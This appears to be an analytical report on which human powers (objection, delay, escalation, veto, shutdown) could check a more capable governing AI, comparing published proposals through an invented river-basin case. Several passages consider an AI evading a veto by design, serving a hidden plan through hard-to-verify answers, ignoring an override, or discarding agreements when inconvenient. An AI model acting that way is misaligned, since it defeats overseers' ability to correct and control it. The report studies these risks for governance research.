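# Human Powers to Advise, Object, Delay and Escalate Under a More Capable AI

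## Powers between control and submission

A human power over an AI system is a right to be told of the system's decisions, question them, delay them or stop them. Debates about very capable AI tend to centre on two arrangements. Under *control*, humans can direct, override or shut down the AI whenever they choose, and their action takes effect. Under *submission*, the AI decides and humans have no recognised way to affect the decision. Human institutions have long held smaller powers over one another that fall between these two, such as the right to give advice, to object and get an answer, to delay a decision for a time, or to refer a dispute to another body. Few published proposals directly address whether people could hold such powers over an AI more capable than they are, and whether the powers would change what the AI does. Much of the relevant evidence comes from human institutions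 and from experiments on weaker systems.

A *governing AI* is an AI system that makes or carries out public decisions and is more capable at this than the people it answers to. A *human council* is any human body that holds powers over such a system, such as an assembly, court, legislature or panel. The *capability gap* is how far the AI exceeds the council in knowledge, reasoning, speed and persuasion.

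An invented case helps to distinguish the powers. A governing AI allocates water and electricity for a river basin. It sets reservoir releases, irrigation shares and turbine output around the clock, and it can correct most bad decisions the next day. A council of 60 people has the rights to object, delay and escalate, though none of them could reproduce the AI's forecasts. The AI proposes to demolish a dam because it has concluded that the basin will do better without it over the coming decades. The villages around the reservoir would lose their water, and nobody could undo the demolition.

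### The powers in order of strength

The table ranks the powers from weakest to strongest by how much the AI may still do after the council has used each one.

| Power | What the AI must do | What it may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Tell the council what it intends to do before it acts | Proceed at once |
| Being consulted | Hear the council's view before it decides | Proceed, with or without regard to that view |
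| Formal objection | Answer a recorded challenge with reasons | Proceed once it has answered |
| Delay | Suspend the decision for a limited time | Proceed when the time runs out |
| Escalation | Submit the dispute to another body or procedure | Whatever the outcome there allows |
| Veto | Give up the decision for good | Propose something else, or leave things as they are |
| Override | Carry out the council's decision in place of its own | Argue against it, and go on with its other work |
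| Shutdown | Stop operating | Nothing, until humans restart it |

*Advisory power* consists of being informed and being consulted. The basin council holds the *challenge powers*, which are objection, delay and escalation.

If the 60 members could only advise, they would hear about the demolition and give their opinions, and the AI could send in the crews the same afternoon. If a member could formally object that the plan ignores the wells of a hill village, the AI would have to address the wells on the record before touching the dam, though it could answer poorly and still proceed. A power to delay would let the members keep the dam standing for a fixed period, whether or not anyone had a good argument. A power to escalate would let them take the dispute to someone other than the AI and the council.

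This order is rough because the strength of each power depends on the circumstances. Escalation is weaker than a long delay if it leads to a body that can only comment, but close to a veto if it leads to a court that can forbid the demolition. The strength of a delay depends on how soon the AI needs to act. If it plans to remove the dam before a flood it predicts for next week, a month's suspension blocks that plan.

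Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the best-known ranking of relations between people and machines, the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At one level the computer acts only if the human approves. At the next it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At higher levels it acts first and informs the human afterwards, then informs the human only on request, then only if it decides to, and at the last level it ignores the human. The restricted time to veto differs from a delay power because a human who objects in time stops the action, while a council that uses a delay power only postpones it, and the action may still go ahead over its objections.

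Shneiderman objects that a single scale of this kind assumes that more automation must bring less human control, and he measures the two separately. Other critics of the 1978 scale divided automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. The basin AI may carry out all four stages, from reading the gauges to opening the gates, while the council still holds challenge powers, strong or weak, over the step from choice to execution.

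*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a newer scale, based on the role the user keeps. At the fourth level the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. At the fifth the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Neither this scale nor Sheridan and Verplank's has a level for a person who can demand a reasoned answer or take the dispute to a third party, which are powers that come from law and politics.

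The off switch also complicates the last row of the table. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, separates power over a system's existence from authority over its behaviour. An owner who can shut an agent down may have no mandate over what it does while it runs. If the basin council had only a shutdown power, it could either accept the demolition or save the dam and lose the AI's management of every pump and turbine in the basin. A threat to shut the AI down would become less believable as the basin grew more dependent on it.

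### Where the middle range begins and ends

The power to advise is the least power people can have without being in submission to an AI. If the AI announces its decisions only after carrying them out, people are in submission, however detailed the announcement.

Arnstein criticised even advisory power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks the ways officials let citizens take part in public programmes. She classed informing and consultation as "tokenism" because people who can only hear and be heard have no assurance that the powerful will heed them. Placation, one rung higher, lets people advise while powerholders keep the right to decide, and she counted that as tokenism too. Arnstein was writing about human officials, but her criticism applies to a governing AI with little change. It describes what is known in this subject as a *ceremonial power*, which exists on paper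 and which people exercise without changing outcomes.

Override and shutdown are forms of control and mark the upper limit of this range. A veto is on the border because it blocks a decision permanently, whereas an objection or a delay still lets the AI proceed in the end. But a veto does not let people choose the alternative. The council could use one to save the dam, but not to make the AI strengthen the dam or pipe water to the hill village. A veto also does not cover omissions. If the AI neglects a crack in the dam wall, the council has no proposal to block.

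How much control a veto gives depends heavily on what it covers. A council that can veto everything can refuse plan after plan until the AI offers the one the council wants, so in effect it can direct the AI. A veto over a short list of irreversible acts, such as demolitions, gives far less leverage and is closer to the challenge powers. For the same reason, a delay has to end. If the council could renew a suspension as often as it liked, it would in effect have a veto.

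### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several forms that a very capable AI might take. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* has an "open-ended mandate to operate in the world" (quoted in a 2020 chapter summary of the book) and pursues broad and possibly very long-range objectives. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that, despite the term's grandeur, an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

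In the river basin, an oracle would tell the council what would happen if the dam came down, and the council would decide whether to hire a demolition crew. A genie ordered to reduce flooding in the lower valley might decide to remove the dam. A sovereign has the standing task of running the basin well, and demolishing the dam is one of many things it decides to do without being asked. A governing AI like the one in the example is therefore a sovereign.

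Humans need special powers least when they deal with an oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) observes that an oracle can influence the world only through its user, so the user can veto its advice by not acting on it. This protection is limited, because the same paper warns that an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and that serve an intricate plan of its own. A genie stops after every command, which gives people a regular chance to reconsider, though not while it is carrying out a command. A sovereign has no natural stopping points, so any pauses for human input must be written into its rules. Challenge powers are one way to do that. For example, they could let an AI run turbines without interruption but require it to stop, answer and wait when a council contests a dam.

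According to the reading-group notes, Bostrom considers the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one. He thinks each form of AI could more or less imitate the others, so they differ mainly in how humans try to keep them safe. He also suggests that a genie or a sovereign might offer a preview of what it is about to do. A preview gives people the power to be informed, and the stronger powers depend on it, since people cannot object to an action they have not heard about.

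The notes describe a problem with previews that arises even without deceit. A large decision has too many consequences to cover in a short conversation, so the AI must summarise, and so selects what people will notice. If it has misunderstood what they value and does not know where it is mistaken, it has no reason to mention the detail that would have alarmed them. A preview helps in the intermediate case, where the AI suspects that some feature of the plan might trouble people but is unsure. A council that relies only on the AI's account of the dam will tend to object to what the AI already thought objectionable.

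### Why seek a middle arrangement

One reason is that control may be impossible once the capability gap is large. The essay *What Success Might Look Like* tries to describe a world in which humans stay in charge of AIs far more capable than they are. In it, Alice runs a company whose research she cannot follow, yet she and other humans can still redirect the AIs, even away from something the AIs are convinced humans want. But the essay assumes that the technical problems have been solved. People in its world can no longer force the AI to do anything, and the essay concedes that a human officer who questions the AIs would never catch one that was trying to deceive him. Human control therefore depends on the goals the AIs have learned, with other AIs as a check. Part of this is usually called *corrigibility*, an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown even when it could resist. If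 developers fail to produce it, nothing makes the AI obey an override.

Close control also takes time. According to the reading-group notes, an AI that waits for consent needs people on hand to give it, such oversight could be prohibitively slow, and closely overseen AIs might lose out to more autonomous ones. Sixty people cannot approve every gate movement in a river basin, though they could perhaps examine one dam.

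Control might be unwise even where it is possible. A council that understands less than the AI will sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one. The risk also depends on who gives the orders. Bostrom lists dependence on a single human among the factors that make it hard to say which form of AI is safest. In the discussion below the notes, the science writer Clay Farris Naff argued that people with a dictator's temperament are not rare, and that this was a reason to let an AI refuse some commands, such as a genocidal one. Whoever can command the basin AI can cut off a town's water, which a council that can only object, delay and refer cannot do.

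The other reason for a middle arrangement is that many people find submission unacceptable, even to a benign AI. Even if every forecast about the dam is correct, the forecasts do not determine how much the reservoir villages should give up so that farms downstream can gain, and the villagers may reasonably think they are owed a part in that decision. *What Success Might Look Like* adds a practical argument. Human values are vague, depend on context and keep changing, so any fixed aim that people give an AI may differ from what they want later, and they need some means of correcting its course. The essay uses this to argue for permanent human control, but the argument also supports the smaller powers if permanent control turns out to be unavailable.

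A mistaken challenge can also do harm. If the AI is benign and nearly always right, each suspension postpones a benefit, and delaying the demolition might mean one more flood. The case for challenge powers therefore depends on how often the AI errs, how well the council chooses which decisions to contest, and how bad an irreversible mistake would be. It also depends on whether the AI complies. If nobody can compel it to obey an override, it may be no easier to compel it to honour a delay.

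### How close AI is to the role in late 2026

Commentators have already applied Bostrom's terms to commercial products. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle. It used the term "genies" for the custom versions that OpenAI released in November 2023, which users could link to actions. Governments now want systems that act with less prompting.

The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2026 that it would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) within two years. *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, gives the aim as "more autonomous execution and decision-making". WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) reports that in September the Cabinet approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions and 32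 AI advisors that assess the likely effects of policies and laws and make recommendations. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* lists targets from a strategy that followed in November, including training 80,000 federal employees in AI and cutting the time that government operations take by at least half. The Cabinet's arrangement is the reverse of the one in the river basin, because in the Cabinet the AI advises and ministers decide.

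Albania presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as its "minister" for public procurement in September 2025. The title overstated Diella's role, since the government did not plan to hand procurement to it alone, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*. Prime Minister Edi Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This would give a firm that has lost a tender a right to information, but how useful that is depends on whether the firm can understand the file.

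The systems also fall short of the role, though they are improving quickly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review from September, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so readers must largely take the estimate on trust. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

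METR's broader update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Running a river basin requires both forecasting the flow, which the next day's gauge readings can check, and judging whether the villages' loss was worth it, which no instrument can check.

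In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can complete in messy real conditions are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that the gap between forecasts and practice is widening. His figures come from work inside AI companies and METR's come mainly from benchmark tasks, so both are at best an indirect guide to how such systems would perform in public administration.

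## Proposals for sharing authority with a more capable AI

Some published proposals let people stop an AI once, before it begins to govern, while others give people standing powers over an AI already at work. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) found no established literature directly addressing a limited governing role for an AI far more capable than humans, so it drew on political theory, the study of institutions and AI safety research instead. A workable power needs a holder, an event that triggers it, a defined effect on the decision and something that makes the AI comply. Few of the existing proposals supply all four.

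### The Last Judge

The oldest of these proposals is a one-time veto over the launch of an AI. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which argues that a superintelligent AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. In the paper's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that served Fred's *volition*, in the paper's sense, would give him box B. The proposed AI would model the volitions of all humanity and act where they strongly agree.

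Such an AI could work exactly as designed and still do terrible things if the programmers had chosen a bad method for working out what people would want. Yudkowsky therefore raised the possibility of a Last Judge, "someone chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A no would keep the AI from starting. After the final decision to go ahead, the AI would run irrevocably and the programmers would have no further special role.

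The judge gets only one bit because Yudkowsky did not want anyone to use the AI to impose their own preferences on humanity. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. Halting the project leaves humanity no worse off than before, but adjusting the result means making a choice that belongs to everyone. A council that can veto everything can also steer through repeated refusals, so he would allow the programmers about three attempts. Picking one option out of three amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, compared with four bits for picking one out of sixteen.

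It is hard to say what should make the judge refuse. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Many would be horrified, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thinks any good future will contain something that horrifies people today, so a judge's horror is poor evidence that the AI has gone wrong. In one of his examples, the AI has let infants develop into minds that never become human adults. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads sophisticated moral arguments for the policy, and must decide whether to shut the AI down.

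Yudkowsky left open whether a Last Judge was necessary. His rule was to trust nothing until people had seen it work better than they do, and he thought a finished theory of safe AI would probably settle which checks that required. The programmers could enforce the judge's veto by not starting the AI, but the system producing the forecast the judge reviews would have to predict the considered wishes of all humanity, so it would already be very capable while the judge was deliberating.

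Under Yudkowsky's plan, people would have no right to object and get an answer after the launch. He guessed that complete silence might be a fitting response to someone who disagreed with the AI. He feared that people who could argue with the AI, or read its reasoning, would stop working out their own views. The AI would instead predict their objections and act on them in advance. People's actual decisions would count for more as they grew wiser, until direct voting could take over. The plan does include something like escalation, though the AI would decide when it was needed. If a young AI found people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down.

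In a 2010 online comment he looked favourably on a second yes-or-no veto, again without any detailed control. It would belong to donors to the Singularity Institute, which had published the paper, with each donor weighted by the share of income given or some other measure of effort. The AI would work out the donors' combined volition rather than have them vote, and that volition could be used for a single veto and nothing else. He added that the AI would need a further rule to keep it from aiming for a result that only just escaped the veto. The same problem arises for any human council whose standards the AI can predict, because the AI can design a plan that falls just short of what the council would block.

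A reader in that discussion complained that the design seemed meant to be perfected and then imposed, with no feedback from the people it was meant to help. One reply compared the AI to a car that steers itself at 250 miles an hour, which a passenger can trust or distrust but cannot help steer. Another said that a capable AI could predict most of the feedback anyway, but that some matters should wait until people actually decide them, because the act of deciding is valuable in itself. That exception is a reason for people to keep their powers even where the AI can perfectly predict what they will say.

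### What a judge could miss

Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that an off switch does not remove the danger of giving an AI the wrong goal. He discusses arrangements that give the switch to an *extrapolated person*, a mind that a computer derives from a real person by a defined procedure, such as adding knowledge and reasoning ability. The donors' veto is close to this type, but the Last Judge of 2004 appears to have been an ordinary human.

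Cederborg describes three ways the safeguard might never operate. The switch might have a technical fault. If the programmers launched the AI only because they trusted the switch, it would then have helped cause the disaster. Reckless people who feel sure of their goal might remove it. A sensible team might also disable it after it had blocked several launches, reasoning that it was probably broken and that a rival was about to launch something worse.

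Even a switch that works perfectly may be held by someone who approves a harmful AI. Suppose that programmers extrapolate a man, Steve, using a procedure with a mistaken assumption about what a human mind is. The result is a very intelligent mind that is not really Steve. It understands the mistake but approves the launch anyway, because it knows it does not derive from a human and is deeply reluctant to interfere with anything humans have started. The real Steve does not object because he does not understand what is wrong with the AI's goal. The AI does not object either, because its goal is defined using the same mistaken assumption.

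Programmers might try to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that produced it. Cederborg argues that this could make matters worse, because the requirement selects for minds that endorse the procedure simply because it produced them, and filters out minds that can see a flaw in it. If the same flaw affects the AI's goal, the requirement removes the minds that would have caught it.

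The argument leaves designers to choose between an ordinary judge, which may not understand the forecast well enough to refuse, and a judge improved enough to understand it, which may no longer represent the person it came from. Cederborg does not estimate how likely these failures are, so his examples do not show that a judge would be useless, and he does not claim that they do. He compares the judge to a seatbelt, which helps a sane driver but endangers one who believes it makes every crash harmless. A human council would make the same mistake if it approved a risky AI because it held a veto.

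### Preview and ratification

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described more fully how someone might inspect an AI's intended actions before it acts. Before launching a sovereign, its developers would build an oracle whose only task was to forecast what the sovereign would do. The oracle could show a reviewer pictures of the predicted future, statistics on how well people would live, and life stories of typical individuals. It could also point out features the reviewer had not thought to ask about. If the forecast showed a ruined world, the developers would scrap the sovereign's code and try again.

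Bostrom also saw drawbacks to previews. Groups that had agreed to accept the outcome of a fair procedure might start fighting once they could see who would win. Reviewers might lose their nerve when they learned what sacrifices a morally better future required, or keep sending drafts back until the future matched their present tastes too closely. He still thought it prudent to use a preview if one was available, but he would give the reviewer only a simple veto, usable a few times before the developers abandoned the project. Yudkowsky would also limit the number of attempts, but he thought that after the last one it might be better to proceed than to let humanity perish.

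If people do nothing, an AI that needs ratification must wait, while an AI subject only to a veto can proceed. In the hypothetical river basin, requiring ratification would keep the dam standing even if the 60 council members were too busy to read the plan, but it would also delay every urgent repair they had not yet approved. Bostrom discussed ratification mainly as a step before launch, when waiting does less harm than it would in the daily running of a basin.

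A separate oracle would also reduce the council's dependence on the governing AI's account of its plans. But the council would then have to trust the oracle, and the oracle would have to be capable enough to predict a system that is beyond human understanding.

### A bounded mandate with human override

Rost describes a standing arrangement that he calls "bounded superintelligent authority". An arrangement qualifies only if it meets five conditions:

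1. An AI whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across a broad range of areas that matter for government, holds a defined role within a system that has several levels of government.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified field, such as resolving failures of coordination, watching for risks to human survival or checking whether states comply with treaties.
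3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
4. The constitution gives human institutions the means to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the AI's role.
5. Humans must periodically reauthorise the arrangement.

Rost wrote these conditions to test the idea, and he does not claim that an arrangement meeting them would be feasible or desirable. He finds that the arrangement fails at least four of six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. He assumes that the AI at least tries to carry out its mandate, because rules of government would not matter if it did not. He considers only a single AI, and notes that several systems checking one another might do better on some of the tests.

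The fourth condition goes beyond the challenge powers. A council that can constrain, replace or dissolve the AI's role whenever it chooses has control, at least on paper. The conditions do not specify how long a suspension can last, which body orders it or what vote it needs. A court that can suspend the AI for a week after hearing evidence would satisfy the fourth condition, and so would a legislature that can suspend it indefinitely by a simple majority.

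Periodic reauthorisation resembles ratification, because humans must renew the AI's mandate for it to continue. This gives people some leverage without requiring them to understand each decision, since they can judge the AI's overall record. But it does little to help in a particular dispute. If the basin AI demolished the dam a year into a five-year mandate, the council could refuse to renew it four years later, but the reservoir villages would already have lost their water.

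The limit on the AI's field could protect the dam more directly. If the mandate covered reservoir releases but not demolition, the AI would have no authority to send in the crews. But it might argue that removing a dam is part of flood management, and someone would have to decide whether that was true. Rost suggests an independent body could review and enforce the boundaries of the mandate. He regards this as a hard but familiar kind of problem in institutional design.

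### Two human chambers and a rule of reversibility

The Gardener Federation is far more detailed. Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, developed it in sessions with five AI chatbots and posted it online to invite criticism. Nobody has reviewed it formally, and he accepts that nobody could put it into practice today.

*The Gardener Federation v1.1* (Assis, 2026) divides power among six bodies. One is a superintelligent system that models the state of the planet and "may analyze but never execute". A human body with two chambers holds an emergency veto and final moral authority. A bureau of scientific critics must challenge the system's major recommendations, partly by rebuilding its models with different data. A tribunal is the final arbiter, though its rulings can be appealed. The other two bodies handle the disclosure of information and test the system's defences.

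In this report's terms, the chambers' veto is closer to a delay power than to a true veto, because others have a period in which they can reverse each veto, and no veto can permanently rule out a class of decisions. The dossier does not say who sits in the two chambers or what majority they need to veto a decision.

The main restraint on decisions is a rule that they must be reversible. Before any decision takes effect, software works out how to undo it. Under the rules that Assis (2026), in *The Gardener Federation Genesis Ledger v1.1*, sets out, a decision with no valid way back is blocked until the tribunal has reviewed it. Undoing a decision must also cost no more than making it did. Anyone who wants a reversal has to put up a stake, which rises with the importance of the decision:

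| Class of decision | Stake needed to reverse it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% of the stake held in the affected tier | 90 days |
| Standard | 10% of the stake held in the affected tier | 180 days |
| Major | 15% of all validators' stake | 365 days |
| Constitutional | 25% of all validators' stake, plus a supermajority of the tribunal | No limit |

The validators are the organisations that maintain the scheme's shared ledger. Requiring a stake discourages frivolous challenges, but it also excludes people who have neither resources nor allies with resources, which might include the residents of a hill village that had lost its wells.

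In the river basin, the rule would stop the demolition, because rebuilding a dam costs far more than blowing one up. It would also stop an emergency release of water ahead of a flood, because nobody can put the water back. The tribunal could presumably allow the release after a review, but the flood might arrive first. Assis makes an exception to the principle by letting certain dividend payments become final after 180 days, though he also writes that nothing may override the principle.

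Assis's scheme has a separate procedure for emergencies, modelled on the dictatorship of the Roman Republic. If two-thirds of the human body and two-thirds of the tribunal agree, a randomly chosen "Warden" holds operational authority for exactly 72 hours. To discourage casual use, everyone who votes in favour immediately gives up their institutional roles until the outcome is known. The Warden cannot rewrite the charter or extend the term, and their orders lapse when it ends. A hearing follows within 24 hours. The Warden is drawn from a list of 7 to 20 candidates, which must include at least one AI if any AI has the required legal standing. An AI could therefore hold executive power for three days, although the superintelligent system in the ordinary structure may only analyse.

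Assis's scheme also lets registered AI systems object to orders. An AI that receives an order can offer a cryptographic proof that it conflicts with the AI's registered commitments. The bureau of critics must then review the order, but the AI gets no vote or veto. Assis concedes that large language models cannot honestly produce such proofs, so it is unclear which AI systems could use this power. The dossier gives humans no equivalent right to a reasoned answer from the superintelligent system. The bureau must challenge the system's recommendations, but the dossier does not require the system to reply.

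Enforcement relies on cryptography. Every official act has to appear on the ledger before it takes effect, and the Warden's key expires after 72 hours. These measures can control access to systems that check the ledger, but they can't stop an AI that has another way to act. If the basin AI controlled the explosives directly, it could demolish the dam without a ledger entry, even though doing so would be unconstitutional. Assis also admits that the thresholds for declaring an emergency are still undecided, and that a clause against capture would limit the actors best able to build the system.

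### Twelve hours of human deliberation

The 369 Peace Treaty Agreement, a scheme from November 2025, is also the unreviewed work of an independent author. It is named for the three questions, six values and nine rules that humans and AIs would share. The clearest power it gives humans appears in a fictional scene set around 2030. Ivan, a project manager, is a "human root validator" in a department where an AI pre-approves 60% of decisions. When the AI suggests a risky deadline, Ivan can declare that it violates a shared value and force 12 hours of human deliberation.

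This delay power has a named holder, a trigger and a fixed length, which is more than most of the other proposals offer. The scene does not explain whether, after the 12 hours, the AI may proceed or the humans may forbid the deadline. Ivan's intervention is called a veto, but that does not settle the point. The value he cites, "mutual vulnerability", is not on the scheme's list of six values, so it is also unclear what counts as a valid ground for stopping the AI.

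Ivan, a validator, earns between 9 and 12 tokens each time one of his vetoes later proves correct. The proposal describes no penalty for a mistaken veto, so a validator who wanted to earn more would veto as many decisions as possible. It also does not identify who judges whether a veto was correct. If the AI is the judge, Ivan's income depends on the system he is supposed to check.

For serious disagreements, the eighth rule sets out a procedure closer to a formal objection. Each side writes an essay stating its position, the two sides exchange essays, and each must then argue the other's case. In the example given, a city AI wants to redesign traffic and a neighbourhood council objects. While arguing for the council, the AI discovers that children walk to school along the affected streets. The council learns that the present layout concentrates pollution near a care home for the elderly.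 They settle on a plan that neither had proposed. This procedure would demand more of an AI than an ordinary written reply, but the rule does not cover cases where the two sides still disagree afterwards. A tribunal settles disputes in several other examples, but there is no explanation of who sits on it.

The author concedes that nothing in the scheme would stop a superintelligent AI from discarding the agreement once it became inconvenient. The author hopes such an AI would keep to it because humans provide novelty it cannot get elsewhere, but puts the chance of success at perhaps 20% or lower. The scheme also plans for the human share of the veto to shrink over time, and in the story it reaches zero in 2143.

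### Constitutions that give people no say in particular decisions

Other writing on constitutions for advanced AI mostly does not discuss such powers. Assis observes that earlier posts on the forum where he published his scheme dealt mainly with limits on language models' behaviour and with failures of cooperation. Some proposals for a "constitution for superintelligence" focus on the values the document should pass on to an AI. A recurring idea is that it should not favour humans over other beings, which is hard to reconcile with a veto that only humans hold.

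Ordinary people can help write such a document. Rost points to research in which constitutions produced by public deliberation guided AI behaviour as effectively as ones designed by experts. This gives people influence before the AI acts, but no way to contest a particular decision later, when they find out what the rules mean in practice. A citizens' assembly, whose members are usually chosen by lot, could in principle both help write the rules and contest later decisions. None of the proposals described here gives such an assembly standing rights over an AI that is already running, although Assis's two chambers could perhaps be filled by lot.

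### The proposals compared

The table sets out the main human powers in each proposal. "Not specified" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Effect on the decision | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Judge (2004) | One appointed person | Review of the predicted outcome before launch | A no prevents the launch | Programmers decline to start the AI |
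| Donors' veto (2010) | The combined extrapolated wishes of donors | The AI's overall process, before it takes effect | One refusal, with no control over details | Not specified, beyond a rule against evading the veto |
| Preview and ratification (2014) | A human reviewer | An oracle's forecast before launch | Rejects the design; a few rejections end the project | Developers withhold the launch |
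| Bounded superintelligent authority (2026) | Human institutions, not named | Not specified for override; periodic for renewal | Constrains, suspends, replaces or dissolves the AI's role | A constitution |
| Gardener Federation: emergency veto (2026) | Two human chambers | An emergency, not defined | Blocks a decision, but others can reverse the veto | Shared ledger and tribunal |
| Gardener Federation: reversibility rule (2026) | Software and a tribunal | No valid way to undo the decision | Blocks it until the tribunal has reviewed it | Shared ledger |
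| 369 scheme (2025) | An individual validator | A claimed breach of a shared value | Forces 12 hours of deliberation; what follows is not specified | The AI's continued willingness |

The proposals describe the strongest powers (refusing a launch, blocking a decision or dissolving the AI's role) in much more detail than the challenge powers. Only the 369 scheme requires an AI to engage with a human objection before a dispute can be resolved, but it sets no standard for an adequate response. It is also the only one that sets how long a person can pause a decision before it takes effect. The Gardener Federation's time limits mostly govern how long people have to undo a decision already made.

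Escalation is the least developed of the three. Only the Gardener Federation and the 369 scheme name a tribunal for disputes, and neither explains how its members would assess a technical claim that the people bringing the dispute could not. Advisory power also gets little attention. The Last Judge and Bostrom's reviewer see a forecast before launch, but neither proposal gives people a right to hear about later decisions in advance. The Gardener Federation requires a ledger entry before each official act, but someone would have to notice and understand the entry in time to respond.

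## Advice and formal objection

Advisory power and formal objection oblige a governing AI to listen or to answer, but not to stop. They can therefore change a decision only if what people say changes the AI's view or if ignoring them has bad consequences for the AI.

### Bagehot's three rights

The journalist Walter Bagehot gave the classic account of power through advice in *The English Constitution* (1867). He wrote that a British monarch had "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn", and that a sensible king would want no others. He imagined the king telling a minister that the decision and the responsibility were the minister's, promising full support, and then explaining why the plan was bad. Bagehot thought such a king might not change the minister's course but would always trouble his mind.

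Consultation gives the monarch information and a hearing before the decision. Encouragement can sway an undecided minister. A warning settles blame in advance, because a minister who ignores it cannot later claim that nobody foresaw the problem.

Bagehot thought much of the monarch's influence would come from experience. Ministers came and went, but a king who had reigned for decades could ask a minister whether he had looked up what happened when an earlier government tried something similar. Bagehot did not expect many kings to be this able, because he thought royal families were generally less able than other families.

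A governing AI would probably have more experience than the people advising it. In the invented river basin, the AI would have the full record of every past decision, while the 60 council members might each serve for only a few years. The council would therefore need to offer something other than knowledge of the past. It also might not be able to rely on fear of blame, which ministers feel but an AI might not.

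### What a less capable adviser can add

People may know far less than an AI about rivers and still know more about what they want, though they do not always have settled wishes for an AI to discover. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports studies in which small groups in Montréal judged photographs of streets. In one study, 12 people assessed 20 streets. In another, 28 residents gave interviews and then rated and ranked street images, partly in small-group discussions. Participants agreed more about some easily visible features than about social qualities such as whether a street was inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria but did not end the disagreement.

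Mushkani also adjusted an image-generating model using many comparisons between images, collected with 30 community organisations. Residents at a workshop then made 2,100 judgments between images from the adjusted and original models. They preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral the other 1,100 times. Training on people's preferences helped, but residents had no clear preference in more than half of the cases. A more capable AI would presumably predict people's wishes better, but it would still struggle to predict wishes that people form only by discussing the question.

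People can also contribute local facts. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite the urban writer Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that large, expert-led redevelopment projects often disregarded what communities knew and harmed neighbourhoods as a result. A governing AI could make the same mistake wherever it lacks data, however well it reasons. Suppose the hill village's wells fill from water seeping out of the reservoir, and no gauge records it. A villager who has watched the wells drop whenever the reservoir was low knows something the AI's forecast omits. This advantage would shrink as the AI installed more sensors.

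Consent differs from information. Even if the AI correctly predicted that the reservoir villagers would agree to move in return for new houses, they would not yet have agreed. If people can only advise the AI, their refusal matters only when the AI's aims or rules give it weight.

### How much advice can get through

Even an adviser who knows something useful may have a reason to exaggerate. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A *sender* knows a fact that matters to a decision and sends a message about it to a *receiver*, who decides. Sending a message takes no effort and carries no direct penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. Here the council is the sender and the AI is the receiver.

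Suppose the AI must decide how much water to reserve for the hill villages once the dam has gone. The council knows how much the villages need, a number between 0 and 1. The AI knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The AI wants to reserve exactly what the villages need, while the council wants to reserve slightly more, by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount reserved and the amount it wanted.

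If the AI believed whatever figure it heard, the council would report the true need plus *b*. The AI would expect this and subtract *b*, so the council would add more, and exact figures would become useless. Rougher messages can still work, such as saying only that the need is "low", "middling" or "high". The AI would then supply the middle of the range that the word stands for.

For this to be stable, the council must have no reason to use the wrong word. At the boundary between "low" and "middling", it must be indifferent between them, which means that the amount it wants must lie halfway between the amounts the two words would produce. Because the council always wants *b* more than the true need, this works only if each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are N messages and the shortest range has length *d*, the ranges add up to N*d* + 2N(N − 1)*b*, which must equal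 1. Since *d* must be greater than zero, N messages are possible only if

2N(N − 1)*b* < 1.

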